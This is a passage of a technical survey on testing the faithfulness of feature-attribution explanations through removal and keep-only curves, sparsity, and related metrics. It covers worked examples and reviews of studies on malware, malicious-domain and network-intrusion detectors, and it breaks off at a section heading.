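The bottom row shows the average score of a random ranking. The accurate ranking beats it by 0.21, and the backwards ranking is 0.17 worse than random. An area of 0.6 is barely better than chance on this model, but without that row someone might think it was a respectable result.

The comparison with random tokens matters because removing tokens damages the output whether or not they are the right ones. *ICE* (2026) tested two criteria for faithfulness on 120 combinations of language model, reasoning task and metric. The first counted an explanation as faithful if removing its tokens lowered the score by enough, while the second required the explanation to beat random tokens. The two criteria disagreed in 44 per cent of cases, and in 92 per cent of those disagreements only the first counted the explanation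 as faithful.

A quicker baseline is a straight line from the curve's first point to its last, which has an area of 0.551 in the example. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) uses this line for models that predict quantities such as house prices. The paper shows that random rankings average out to the line if the model is additive, meaning that the effect of changing one feature doesn't depend on the others. The logistic model is additive in its total but not in its probability. Removing feature 3 from the full input lowers the probability by 0.029, but removing it after features 1 and 2 lowers it by 0.150. The random average (0.630) is therefore well above the line, so it is safer to run actual random rankings.

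No ranking has a smaller area here than 1, 2, 3, 4. Hama and colleagues prove that ranking by Shapley value is optimal for any model that, like this one, is an increasing function of an additive model, but it isn't always optimal for other models. Suppose removing feature 1 alone lowers a model's output by 3, feature 2 alone by 2 and feature 3 alone by 1, but features 1 and 2 overlap, so removing both lowers it by only 3.5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Removing the features in that order gives total drops of 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Removing feature 3 before feature 2 gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which is a better curve. Hama and colleagues, who constructed this kind of case, don't think either measure is mistaken. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order of removal, while the curve uses only one order.

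The curve also doesn't reflect the sizes of the attributions. In the logistic example, attributions of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the same area as attributions of 300, 2, 1 and 0, although the second set badly exaggerates feature 1.

### Which score, at which k, on how many samples

A tester can report the removal score at a single $k$ instead of the area. This makes sense if people will only see a fixed number of features, as when a security analyst looks at the top ten. But a score at one $k$ can miss a mistake in the ranking. In the logistic example, the ranking 1, 3, 2, 4 scores 0.731 at $k=1$, the same as the accurate ranking. At $k=2$ it scores 0.500, while the accurate ranking scores 0.269. At $k=4$ every ranking scores 0.119, so the score can't distinguish between them.

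The area depends on where the curve stops. If the tester removes only two features and divides by 2, the accurate ranking has an area of 0.678, not 0.417. Drichel and Meyer stop after ten characters, while Petsiuk and colleagues plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed. Fractions are more useful when inputs differ in length, because ten tokens are a fifth of VulDeePecker's 50-token input but a negligible part of an Android app with 520,000 instructions. Some researchers don't divide by the number of features, which makes the accurate ranking's area 1.67 instead of 0.417. Two published areas are comparable only if the model, data, axis, range and replacement value are the same.

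Some testers record classification accuracy instead of the class score. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) does this in its test of network intrusion detectors, and still uses the name "descriptive accuracy". Accuracy is easier to interpret but coarser. With a threshold of 0.5, the logistic model keeps its original prediction at $k=1$ and changes it at $k=2$, so accuracy does not show the fall in class score from 0.982 to 0.731. Accuracy measured against true labels can also rise when the explanation is good, because removing the features behind a wrong prediction can correct it. Counting how often the model keeps its original prediction avoids this problem.

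The score should also match the ranking. Removing a feature with a large negative attribution should raise the class score. If feature 4 in the example had a weight of −1, removing it from the full input would raise the score from 0.953 to 0.982. For this reason, *Explainable AI for Trees* uses the model's output when it removes features in order of how far they push the output up, or in order of how far they push it down. It uses accuracy when it ranks features by absolute size, which mixes positive and negative attributions. A tester who ranks by absolute size but looks for a falling class score may penalise an explanation for correctly finding evidence against the prediction.

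A curve for one sample tests only one explanation, so judging a method requires many samples and ideally several models. *Explainable AI for Trees* averages each curve over 100 test samples for each of ten models, trained on different splits of the data. Even then, an average removal score of 0.5 could mean that every sample scores about 0.5, or that half score 1 and half score 0. In the second case the method works on half the inputs and fails on the rest, so it helps to report the spread along with the average.

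### The same test under other names

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the *deletion* metric for images, which is the area under the removal curve. Like Warnecke and colleagues, they consider a smaller area better. On one photograph of an albatross, Hama and colleagues got a deletion area of 0.27 with integrated gradients. They interpret this to mean that about 27 per cent of the pixels must be removed before the classifier can no longer recognise the albatross at all.

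In research on text, the usual measure is *comprehensiveness*, from the benchmark *ERASER* (2019). It is the original score minus the score after removal:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_c - DA_k(x, f)$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means the model's output drops further when the top-ranked features are removed. In the logistic example, the accurate ranking has a comprehensiveness of $0.982 - 0.269 = 0.713$ at $k=2$. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists the same quantity as "sensitivity".

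*Fidelity-plus* also measures a drop. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, defines one version as the average fall in the original class's probability when the most relevant features are masked. He calls it equivalent to the deletion score. The idea is the same, but the values differ because fidelity-plus measures the drop at one mask, while deletion measures an area. His other version uses accuracy, and its formula as printed counts the predictions that stay the same after masking. That conflicts with his statement that higher is better, because masking the features identified by a good explanation should change the predictions. Before reusing the measure, it is worth checking whether the code counts changed or unchanged predictions.

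*Area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, refers to two different calculations. In *ERASER* and *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, it is the average drop over several values of $k$. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022), it is the drop at a single percentage of words, averaged over samples. When the first version averages over every $k$ from 1 to the number of features, it gives the same information as the area under the removal curve. In the logistic example, the average drops are 0.672 for the accurate ranking and 0.286 for the backwards one, and the gap of 0.387 equals the gap between their areas.

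### Keeping only the top features

The keep-only test reverses the removal test by removing everything except the top $k$ features. If these are the features the model relies on, its score should stay close to the original. This checks whether the features are enough on their own, not just whether the model needs them, which is what the removal test checks.

The removal test and the keep-only test can give different results. Suppose an alarm model gives a high score only when a door is open and the lights are off. An explanation that names only the door passes the removal test at $k=1$, because closing the door lowers the score. It fails the keep-only test, because an open door alone doesn't produce a high score. Together, the results show that the explanation includes a feature the model needs for a high score but leaves out another. When either of two features is enough for a high score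 and both are present, an explanation that names only one passes the keep-only test but fails the removal test, so the removal test can be misleading.

*ERASER* calls the keep-only measure *sufficiency* and defines it as the original score minus the score with only the selected features. Lower values are better, which is confusing given the name. *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection* (2026) uses a similar measure, "Average Drop %", which divides the loss by the original score and counts any gain as zero. La Rosa's fidelity-minus masks the least relevant features, so it is also a keep-only test. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) uses both tests, deleting the most relevant features in one and the least relevant in the other.

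Petsiuk and colleagues measure the area under a keep-only curve and call it *insertion*. They start from a blurred image and restore the original pixels, most important first. They avoid a plain canvas because the classifier can label an oval patch of pixels on a plain background as a balloon.

If both tests use the same replacement value, the keep-only curve for a ranking is the removal curve for the reversed ranking, read from right to left. In the logistic example, keeping the top 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 features gives scores of 0.119, 0.731, 0.953, 0.982 and 0.982, which is the table's second row in reverse order. The measures for the accurate ranking, with $k=2$ where a single $k$ is needed, are as follows.

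| Measure | What it computes | Value | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal score | Score without the top features | 0.269 | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness, fidelity-plus (probability) | Original score minus removal score | 0.713 | Higher |
| Deletion | Area under the removal curve | 0.417 | Lower |
| AOPC, averaged over $k$ = 1 to 4 | Average drop | 0.672 | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Original score minus keep-only score | 0.029 | Lower |
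| Average Drop % | Sufficiency as a share of the original score | 3.0% | Lower |
| Insertion | Area under the keep-only curve | 0.804 | Higher |

*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) uses a version of the insertion test that needs no replacement value. The test adds features in ranked order until every record in the dataset with the same values for those features gets the same prediction as the sample. The score is the number of features needed. If the logistic model's dataset contained every combination of zeros and ones, the accurate ranking would need one feature, because feature 1 alone guarantees a total of at least 1, and the backwards ranking would need three. In a small dataset, few records may share the same values, which makes the condition easier to meet.

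### Why sparsity belongs next to the score

An explanation that selects every feature is useless to a reader, but it passes both tests because removing every feature ruins the prediction and keeping them all preserves it. Even with a fixed $k$, an explanation can rank the right features first and still mark thousands of others as important.

Warnecke and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation and LEMNA, a black-box method designed for security, to compute attributions for the instructions in a malicious Android app. They scaled the values to between −1 and 1 and counted the features above 0.2. Layer-wise relevance propagation left 14 features to inspect, while LEMNA left 2,048.

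They therefore measure *sparsity*, the extent to which an explanation gives most features an attribution near zero. The attributions are first scaled to the range from −1 to 1 and collected in a normalised histogram $h$. The *mass around zero* is the share of attributions that lie within a distance $r$ of zero:

$$MAZ(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\,dx, \qquad r \in [0, 1]$$

For a sparse explanation, this share rises steeply at small $r$ and then levels off. The area under the curve summarises this shape, and here a larger area is better. Apart from rounding in the histogram, the area equals 1 minus the average absolute value of the scaled attributions, which makes the calculation easy to check. For example, if the tester divides by the largest attribution, 3, 2, 1 and 0 scale to 1, 0.667, 0.333 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so the area is also 0.5.

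Sparsity does not measure descriptive accuracy. Attributions of 3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0 for the same logistic model raise the sparsity area from 0.5 to 0.71 but leave the removal area at 0.417, because the order of the features hasn't changed. These attributions are less faithful, since feature 2 has two-thirds of feature 1's weight but gets only a tenth of its attribution. An explanation can also be perfectly sparse and highlight the wrong feature. Because the scaling depends on the largest value, one extreme attribution can make all the others look negligible.

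Drichel and Meyer combine the measures by multiplying the sparsity area by 1 minus the removal area. The product is lower for an explanation that is sparse but ranks the wrong features first. But distorting the sizes of the attributions can still raise it. In the logistic example, it rises from 0.29 for the correct attributions to 0.42 for the distorted ones. Reporting the two areas separately is better because it shows whether a method did well by finding the right features or by giving most features small attributions.

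## What the removal test has shown in computer security

Warnecke and colleagues designed their version of the removal test for security analysts, who often have to act on a short list of features because a large Android app, unlike a photograph with a heat map, has too much in it for a person to examine in full. After an alert about an app, an analyst might look at the ten features that an explanation ranks highest and then decide whether to block it. If those ten had little effect on the detector's output, the analyst is checking the wrong features and may dismiss a real attack.

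Explanations also need checking because attackers change their malware when they learn what a detector looks for. A detector that depends on something easy to change will soon stop working. Defenders want to find that weakness before attackers do, and an inaccurate explanation can hide it.

An attacker can also alter an input so that the explanation no longer describes the prediction. Warnecke and colleagues review published attacks of this kind and rate all the methods they tested as weak against them. Their removal scores come from ordinary samples, so they don't measure how accurate an explanation would be for a file built to distort the explanation.

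### Six explanation methods on four detectors

The study compared integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and plain gradients. Plain gradients, the simplest of the white-box methods, use the derivative $\partial y / \partial x_i$ as the attribution for feature $i$, which measures how strongly the output $y$ responds to a tiny change in that feature. Like LIME, LEMNA queries the network on altered copies of the input, but it fits a mixture of several linear models to the outputs.

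Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published detectors. Two are fully connected networks, one is a convolutional network (which detects local patterns), and one is a recurrent network (which processes a sequence in order).

| Detector | Input | Network | Data | Accuracy | How they removed a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Permissions, function calls and other properties of an Android app | Fully connected | 129,013 apps | 98.0% | Set it to zero |
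| Mimicus+ | 135 properties of a PDF file | Fully connected | 10,000 files | 99.4% | Set it to zero |
| DAMD | Instructions of an Android app | Convolutional | 2,123 apps | 94.9% | Replaced it with a no-op |
| VulDeePecker | 50 tokens of C or C++ code | Recurrent | 39,757 pieces of code | 90.8% | Replaced its vector with zeros |

The study first checked whether the choice of explanation method matters by counting how many of the top ten features each pair of methods shared (the top 50 for DAMD). The lists differed considerably, and for VulDeePecker every method picked a different top ten. Two analysts using different methods could therefore get quite different explanations of the same alert.

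The next table gives the area under each removal curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Type | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | White-box | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | Black-box | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
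| Plain gradients | White-box | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | Black-box | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | Black-box | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

Integrated gradients has the smallest area on three detectors. On VulDeePecker, LIME's area is smaller by 0.003, a margin too small to mean much. The two methods disagreed about which call mattered in the buffer overflow example, which also used VulDeePecker. A tester would need the removal curves for that sample, rather than the averages, to tell which explanation was more accurate.

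Warnecke and colleagues are not surprised that white-box methods do better, because these methods can use information inside the network. But plain gradients, also a white-box method, has a slightly worse mean area than LIME. Plain gradients does badly on DAMD and VulDeePecker even though its explanations are sparse. On DAMD, its sparsity area is 0.949, close to the maximum of 1, so it gives an analyst a short list of mostly unhelpful instructions.

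DAMD accounts for much of the gap between the methods. Leaving it out of the averages shrinks the lead of integrated gradients over LIME from 0.15 to 0.06. LEMNA's area of 0.983 on DAMD means the network's score barely moved when the testers removed the instructions LEMNA ranked highest. Only removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients or relevance propagation changed the score much. An app can contain hundreds of thousands of instructions, and LIME and LEMNA each used 500 altered copies, very few for estimating that many contributions. More copies might help the black-box methods but would take longer, and LEMNA already needed about an hour for the largest app.

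The black-box methods had a second problem, which is that they learn from how the prediction changes across the altered copies and so need some copies to get the opposite label. That rarely happens with benign Android apps, because switching off features seldom makes a harmless app look malicious. For about two-thirds of the Drebin+ samples, fewer than 5 per cent of the copies changed label. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero, so any ranking of those features is arbitrary and removing them in order doesn't test SHAP's explanation. This may be part of the reason for SHAP's poor area on Drebin+, although LIME had the same problem and did much better.

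The study doesn't include random rankings, so it shows which methods did better than others but not whether SHAP's 0.891 on Drebin+ is better than chance.

### Different explanations from the same input

The three white-box methods always give the same explanation for the same input and network. The black-box methods choose their altered copies at random, so their explanations can change from run to run. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on the same samples and measured the average share of top features that two runs had in common.

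LIME was the most consistent black-box method, but its runs shared only 48 per cent of their top ten features on Drebin+ and 45 per cent on Mimicus+ and VulDeePecker. SHAP's runs shared 26 per cent on Drebin+. On DAMD, two LIME runs shared about 2 of their top 50 instructions on average, and two SHAP runs shared fewer than one. The paper reports a white-box advantage of at least 2.5 times on every dataset, but the smallest factor is about 2.1, based on LIME's 48 per cent overlap on Drebin+.

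This instability matters even when a method has a good average area, because an analyst normally sees only one run, and a second might have highlighted different features. The instability also makes LIME's small lead on VulDeePecker less convincing, since another set of altered copies could reverse it.

Outsiders who can only query a detector can't apply a white-box method to it. Warnecke and colleagues tried to get around this by model stealing. They trained new networks with one, two or three layers to imitate the detector's answers, then explained those networks with relevance propagation. The resulting explanations shared about 70 per cent of the top ten features with explanations of the original network for Drebin+, and about 55 per cent for Mimicus+.

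The researchers consider explaining an imitation of the detector a good alternative to black-box methods. But the explanation may describe the imitation more accurately than the original. An outsider could check this with the removal test, by removing the features that matter to the imitation and querying the original detector on what is left, but the researchers measured only the overlap between explanations.

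### What the detectors had learned

Warnecke and colleagues also read the explanations as an analyst would, and found that the detectors relied partly on accidents of the training data.

In Mimicus+, the strongest evidence of a malicious PDF was the amount of JavaScript. This makes some sense, because JavaScript appeared in 88 per cent of the malicious files and 6 per cent of the benign ones. But because the model relies so heavily on a few indicators, an attacker might escape detection by avoiding or disguising JavaScript. Other influential features, such as the number of boxes in US letter size, had no obvious connection with security.

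Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, an entry in the app launcher and permission to use the internet as signs that an app was harmless, although malicious apps in the dataset often had them too. Its evidence for malware was more sensible. For example, it gave much weight to permission to send text messages, which one common family of Android malware uses to make money by secretly texting premium numbers.

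Explanations of VulDeePecker highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests that the network had memorised quirks of its training code. For DAMD, the highlighted instructions matched malicious behaviour. In the GoldDream malware family, they belonged to the function that intercepts text messages and phone calls. According to the paper's conclusion, all four detectors rely on irrelevant artefacts, but the paper describes only sensible patterns for DAMD.

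How far these findings can be trusted depends on the detector. On Mimicus+, the detection score fell sharply after the testers removed the 25 features that integrated gradients ranked highest, so those features mattered as a group. The test doesn't show whether the number of letter-sized boxes mattered on its own. Finding out would require changing that number in real files and checking whether the prediction changes.

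### Domain names made by malware

Drichel and Meyer ran experiments of this kind on classifiers that recognise domain names generated by malware. An infected computer needs to contact the attacker's server for instructions. If the malware contained a fixed address, defenders could block it, so many kinds of malware use an algorithm to generate a large number of names and try them one by one. Defenders have to recognise all of these names, because the attacker can reach the infected computer by registering any one of them.

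The classifiers are neural networks that take only the characters of the name as input. In the usual test, the version that separates benign from malicious names is 99.86 per cent accurate. Another version also identifies which of 106 algorithms produced a name. Drichel and Meyer used this second version to compare 20 white-box explanation methods. They trained four networks on different parts of one dataset and computed the explanations on about 1.2 million names from another. For each name, they removed up to ten of the highest-ranked characters, once by deleting them and once by replacing them with padding.

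Different methods did best under the two kinds of removal. The table shows the five methods selected for further work. B-cos and deep Taylor are also white-box methods, and the two versions of relevance propagation differ in their rule for passing relevance back through the network.

| Method | Area with deletion (rank of 20) | Area with padding (rank of 20) | Sparsity area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.128 (1) | 0.259 (7) | 0.751 |
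| Deep Taylor | 0.131 (2) | 0.303 (12) | 0.663 |
| B-cos | 0.133 (3) | 0.200 (1) | 0.648 |
| Relevance propagation, "z plus" rule | 0.156 (6) | 0.228 (2) | 0.599 |
| Relevance propagation, "alpha 2 beta 1" rule | 0.198 (17) | 0.392 (18) | 0.791 |

Deleting characters also shortens the name, which can distort the result. One algorithm, Qadars, always puts exactly 12 characters before the ending (such as `.com`). Deleting one leaves 11, a length Qadars never produces, so the network's score for Qadars may fall even if the deleted character was unimportant. When Drichel and Meyer modified Qadars to generate names of every possible length, the network recognised the names best at the original length, and recognition fell abruptly just above it.

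All 20 methods have smaller areas with deletion than with padding, which fits this account. Some of the fall in the deletion curves is probably due to the change in length rather than the accuracy of the explanations. Removing random characters, both by deletion and by padding, would have shown how much of the fall comes from removal alone, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

Drichel and Meyer chose the five methods for other properties as well as their removal scores. They included the "alpha 2 beta 1" rule because it had the sparsest explanations, even though its removal areas were among the worst. They included Deep Taylor because its explanations varied least across the four networks, and called this property stability. It differs from the stability that Warnecke and colleagues measured by running a method repeatedly on one network. B-cos isn't directly comparable with the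 rest because it requires changes to the network, so its score is for a different model, which also predicted slightly less well.

### Testing what the explanations suggested

Drichel and Meyer grouped similar attributions by computer and went through the groups by hand. They found five ways the data made the task too easy.

The clearest example was the prefix "www.", which explanations for benign domain names often highlighted. It appeared in 3,382 benign names in the training data but only 183 malicious ones. To test whether the classifiers relied on it, Drichel and Meyer added it to the front of 585,907 malicious names that the classifiers had caught. The classifiers then accepted 434,916 of them (74 per cent) as benign, so an attacker could presumably have evaded detection the same way.

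The explanations also highlighted dots, apparently because dots indicate how long a name is and how many parts it has. Benign names in the training data had about seven dots on average, while malicious ones had about one. In the experiment with the modified Qadars names, the share classified as benign jumped at 69, 133 and 197 characters, the lengths at which a valid name needs another dot. At some lengths, the network classified more than half of the names as benign.

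In another experiment, Drichel and Meyer trained the classifiers without any domain names from the malware Mirai, which uses only the endings `.online`, `.support` and `.tech`. The classifiers then labeled every Mirai name ending in `.support` benign and all the others malicious, even though neither `.support` nor `.tech` appeared in the remaining training data. The attributions suggested that the networks were responding to the last two letters of `.tech`, which match the Swiss ending `.ch`. That ending appeared in 2,063 malicious training names and only 51 benign ones.

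The last problem was that 7.6 per cent of the benign names were invalid, for example because they had no proper ending, while all the malicious names were valid. Many benign names also came from the university whose network supplied the data. A classifier could do well by recognising invalid names and the university's addresses.

With these shortcuts removed, the classifier saw only valid, varied names, and only the part of each name that its owner registers. Its accuracy fell from 99.86 to 89.1 per cent, and the share of benign names it wrongly flagged rose from 0.26 to 10.5 per cent.

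These experiments are much stronger evidence for the explanations than the removal scores are. A small removal area shows that the highlighted characters mattered in some way, while adding "www." tests a specific claim about the classifier. The experiments provide less evidence about whether the removal test picked the right methods. All five methods showed the patterns for dots, "www." and endings, including the one that ranked 17th and 18th, so Drichel and Meyer might have found the same faults without the test. They also compared the methods on the network that identifies algorithms, but ran the "www." experiment on the networks that only separate benign names from malicious ones.

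### What the intrusion-detection studies compute

Network intrusion detectors classify traffic records as normal or as some type of attack, using features such as duration and packet size. The E-XAI framework was an early attempt to evaluate black-box explanation methods in this field on the whole set of security criteria. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) describes E-XAI as assessing explanations on descriptive accuracy, sparsity, stability, efficiency, robustness and completeness. E-XAI applied SHAP and LIME to seven kinds of model, including random forests and neural networks, on three datasets.

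*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) extends this work to the white-box methods integrated gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLift. It applies a neural network to each of the same three datasets: NSL-KDD (148,517 records, 41 features), CICIDS-2017 (about 2.8 million records, 78 features) and RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 (about 31 million records, 29 features).

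The paper borrows the term "descriptive accuracy" from Warnecke and colleagues, but it describes a different calculation. It says that the researchers leave out the top features "when training and testing the AI model". They therefore plot

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f_{-k}(x_j) = y_j\right]$$

where $f_{-k}$ is a new network trained without the $k$ top features, $y_j$ is the true label of record $j$, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table compares this with the tests in the other two studies.

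| Study | Ranking | Network tested | Removed features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | One per sample | The original | Replaced with zero or a no-op | Score for the predicted class |
| Drichel and Meyer | One per sample | The original | Deleted or padded | Score for the predicted class |
| *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* | One for the whole dataset | Retrained for each $k$ | Left out completely | Accuracy |

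Retraining avoids the need for a replacement value, but the new network may learn to use features that the original ignored, so the result may not describe the original. The paper's list of steps is less clear than its sentence about training. In the list, the model "uses" all features except the top $k$, which could mean either retraining the network or replacing feature values in the original. The values of $k$ also differ between passages. Anyone reusing the method would need to check the code on both points.

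On the SIMARGL data, accuracy fell from roughly 0.7 to 0.3 for integrated gradients and relevance propagation, which is about the level of random guessing among the three labels. This drop may be weaker evidence for the two methods than its size suggests, because the dataset has only 29 features and a network with most of them removed might do badly however they were ranked. On NSL-KDD, accuracy also declined, especially for relevance propagation.

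The results on CICIDS-2017 were different. Accuracy fell only from about 0.85 to 0.79 with integrated gradients and DeepLift, and it stayed level or rose with relevance propagation. The paper concludes that relevance propagation consistently did best, which doesn't fit this result. It suggests that accuracy changed so little because all the features may contribute almost equally, or because the remaining features may contain much of the same information as the removed ones. The second explanation seems likely, because the features include both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length. Each can be calculated from the other, so a network retrained without one of them still has the same information.

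Accuracy can also hide damage when one label is much more common than the others, because a network can score well by giving nearly every record that label. Tolay makes the same point about intrusion detection in general and recommends measures that count false alarms and missed attacks separately.

Using a single ranking for each dataset adds some uncertainty. The researchers computed the ranking three times, and on CICIDS-2017 the runs shared only 55 to 65 per cent of their top 20 features, even though the explanations of individual records were repeatable. They attribute the difference to the choice of records used for the ranking. A removal curve might therefore look different with another selection of records.

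Another test in the same paper, called "completeness", is closer to the original removal test. The researchers take one record, change its top-ranked feature in small steps and check whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, they move on to the next feature. The score is the share of records for which the prediction eventually changes. This test needs no retraining, so it examines the network that produced the prediction. Warnecke and colleagues use "completeness" differently, to mean whether a method can produce a meaningful explanation for every possible input.

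### Studies that leave the test out

Some later work uses the companion criteria without testing descriptive accuracy. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) takes its definitions of sparsity and efficiency from Warnecke and colleagues and its definition of stability from another source. It compares SHAP with VoTE-XAI, which looks for a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features have. Both methods were applied to 268 alerts from models made of many decision trees, using three datasets of attacks on mobile networks.

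VoTE-XAI's explanations were shorter than SHAP's. On one dataset, they contained 6 to 15 features, while SHAP gave 20 to 25 features a positive attribution. The methods also differed on particular features. In one type of attack, a counter in the packets returned by the target appeared in 97 per cent of VoTE-XAI's explanations, but SHAP gave it an average importance of zero. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani take such cases as evidence that SHAP misses critical features.

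The low value SHAP gives the counter could also be right. VoTE-XAI's guarantee has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur in real traffic, so it may need to include a feature that makes little difference in practice. Replacing the counter in the same alerts and rerunning the models would show how much their scores depend on it, which measuring sparsity, stability and efficiency can't do.

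Tolay also leaves descriptive accuracy out of the research questions and concentrates on how much computation explanations require and how stable they are. On traffic from internet-connected devices, computing SHAP values for 5,000 records took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, another model that combines decision trees. The random forest's explanations were more stable than XGBoost's under small input changes that didn't alter the predicted class. These results are useful for choosing a detector, but stability doesn't establish descriptive accuracy, because a method can give the same wrong explanation every time.

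Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, judge explanations by security knowledge instead. They object that measures of fidelity ignore whether an explanation means anything to an analyst. For each type of attack, they draw up a set $F$ of features that ought to matter according to public catalogues of attack and defence techniques. They compare it with the set $E$ of top-ranked features:

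$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|F|}$$

If an explanation lists ten features, the catalogue set contains five, and four appear in both, precision is 0.4 and recall is 0.8. Alquliti and colleagues applied these measures to SHAP explanations of two neural network detectors and a random forest detector. The neural networks scored higher than the random forest when only a few top features counted.

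This measures agreement with experts, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of descriptive accuracy. An explanation that correctly exposed the "www." shortcut would probably score badly, because no catalogue would list the prefix as a sign of a harmless name. A low score can mean that the detector relies on the wrong features, or that SHAP has misdescribed a sound detector. An analyst needs to know which, because a faulty detector has to be replaced, while a faulty explanation only calls for a new explanation method. If the explanation has already scored well on a test against the model itself, low agreement with the catalogue is a good reason to suspect the detector.

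### How far the results agree

Integrated gradients has the best record in these studies. It had the smallest area on three of the four detectors that Warnecke and colleagues tested, and on the domain names when Drichel and Meyer deleted characters. But it ranked seventh when they used padding instead on the same names and networks, so its rank depends on how the tester removes features.

Relevance propagation is harder to judge because it is a family of methods. Drichel and Meyer tested 12 of its rules. The areas ranged from 0.140 to 0.200 for deletion and from 0.228 to 0.392 for padding, so a recommendation to use relevance propagation is of little use without a specific rule.

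The evidence that white-box methods beat black-box ones is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Drichel and Meyer tested only white-box methods, partly because Warnecke and colleagues had already found them better. The 2025 white-box comparison emphasises advantages in robustness and completeness. Among these studies, only Warnecke and colleagues used the original removal test on both kinds of method, with 500 altered copies per input for LIME and LEMNA. Their results support integrated gradients over LIME at that setting, especially for very long inputs, but don't show how LIME would do on short inputs with many more copies.

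For someone with access to a detector's parameters, integrated gradients is a sensible method to try first and compare with at least one other method and random rankings on the same detector.

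## When the removal test gives a wrong verdict

Integrated gradients did best in the security studies, but *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) found that it did worse than a random ranking of the pixels on photographs. Hooker and colleagues trained a new network after each removal, whereas Warnecke and colleagues kept the original one. Without retraining, integrated gradients had seemed to work on the photographs too, so the verdict depended partly on whether the testers retrained the network.

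### Unnatural inputs

A network trained on whole photographs may fail on any photograph with large holes in it, wherever the holes are. The score after removal then falls because the input is unlike the training photographs, so even a poor explanation looks faithful.

Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, so the first network's drop in accuracy is poor evidence about which pixels mattered.

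The removal test may be wrong if removing features in random order lowers the score almost as fast as removing them in the explanation's order. Another warning sign is that the best-scoring method changes when the tester uses a different replacement value. On the malware domain names, for example, such a change moved integrated gradients from first to seventh place.

Choosing a more natural replacement value to avoid this problem can change what the test measures. Suppose a model receives a person's height in both centimetres and inches but uses only the centimetres. The tester removes the centimetre value from the record of someone who is 190 cm (75 inches) tall.

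| Replacement | What the model receives | Effect on the score | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with the average | 170 cm, 75 inches | Changes | The two heights contradict each other |
| Resampling from other records | A random height in cm, 75 inches | Changes by varying amounts | Most draws are contradictory, and the tester needs many of them |
| Imputing from the other features | 190 cm, 75 inches | None | The test misses the only feature the model uses |

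Imputing gives the most natural input, but it tests whether a feature adds information to the others. Masking and resampling test whether the model uses the feature, at the risk of testing it on inputs where its behaviour is arbitrary. If $S$ is the set of features the tester keeps, the difference between resampling and a full version of imputing is

$$v_{\text{resample}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{impute}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

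The first average takes values for the removed features $\bar S$ from any record, and the second takes them only from records that match $x$ on the features in $S$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two averages agree for every model only when the features are independent. They also note that generating realistic replacements usually requires a second model, which then needs to be validated.

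The replacement value can also favour one explanation method over another. LIME sets features to zero, so a removal test that does the same suits it well. According to Sarpong and Commey, integrated gradients computed from an all-zero baseline and from an average baseline can give most features opposite signs. Each explanation may be accurate relative to its own baseline, but a removal test that uses zeros would probably score the first higher.

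Madsen (2024), in *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, changes the model instead. He hides random tokens during training, so that inputs with tokens removed for the test resemble those the model was trained on. But developers have to choose this method before training, and the results don't carry over to an ordinary model already in use. Madsen found that explanations of ordinary models were faithful for some models and tasks but not others, while explanations of his specially trained models were consistently faithful. This difference could mean that the test had become more reliable or that the models had become easier to explain.

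### Features that can stand in for each other

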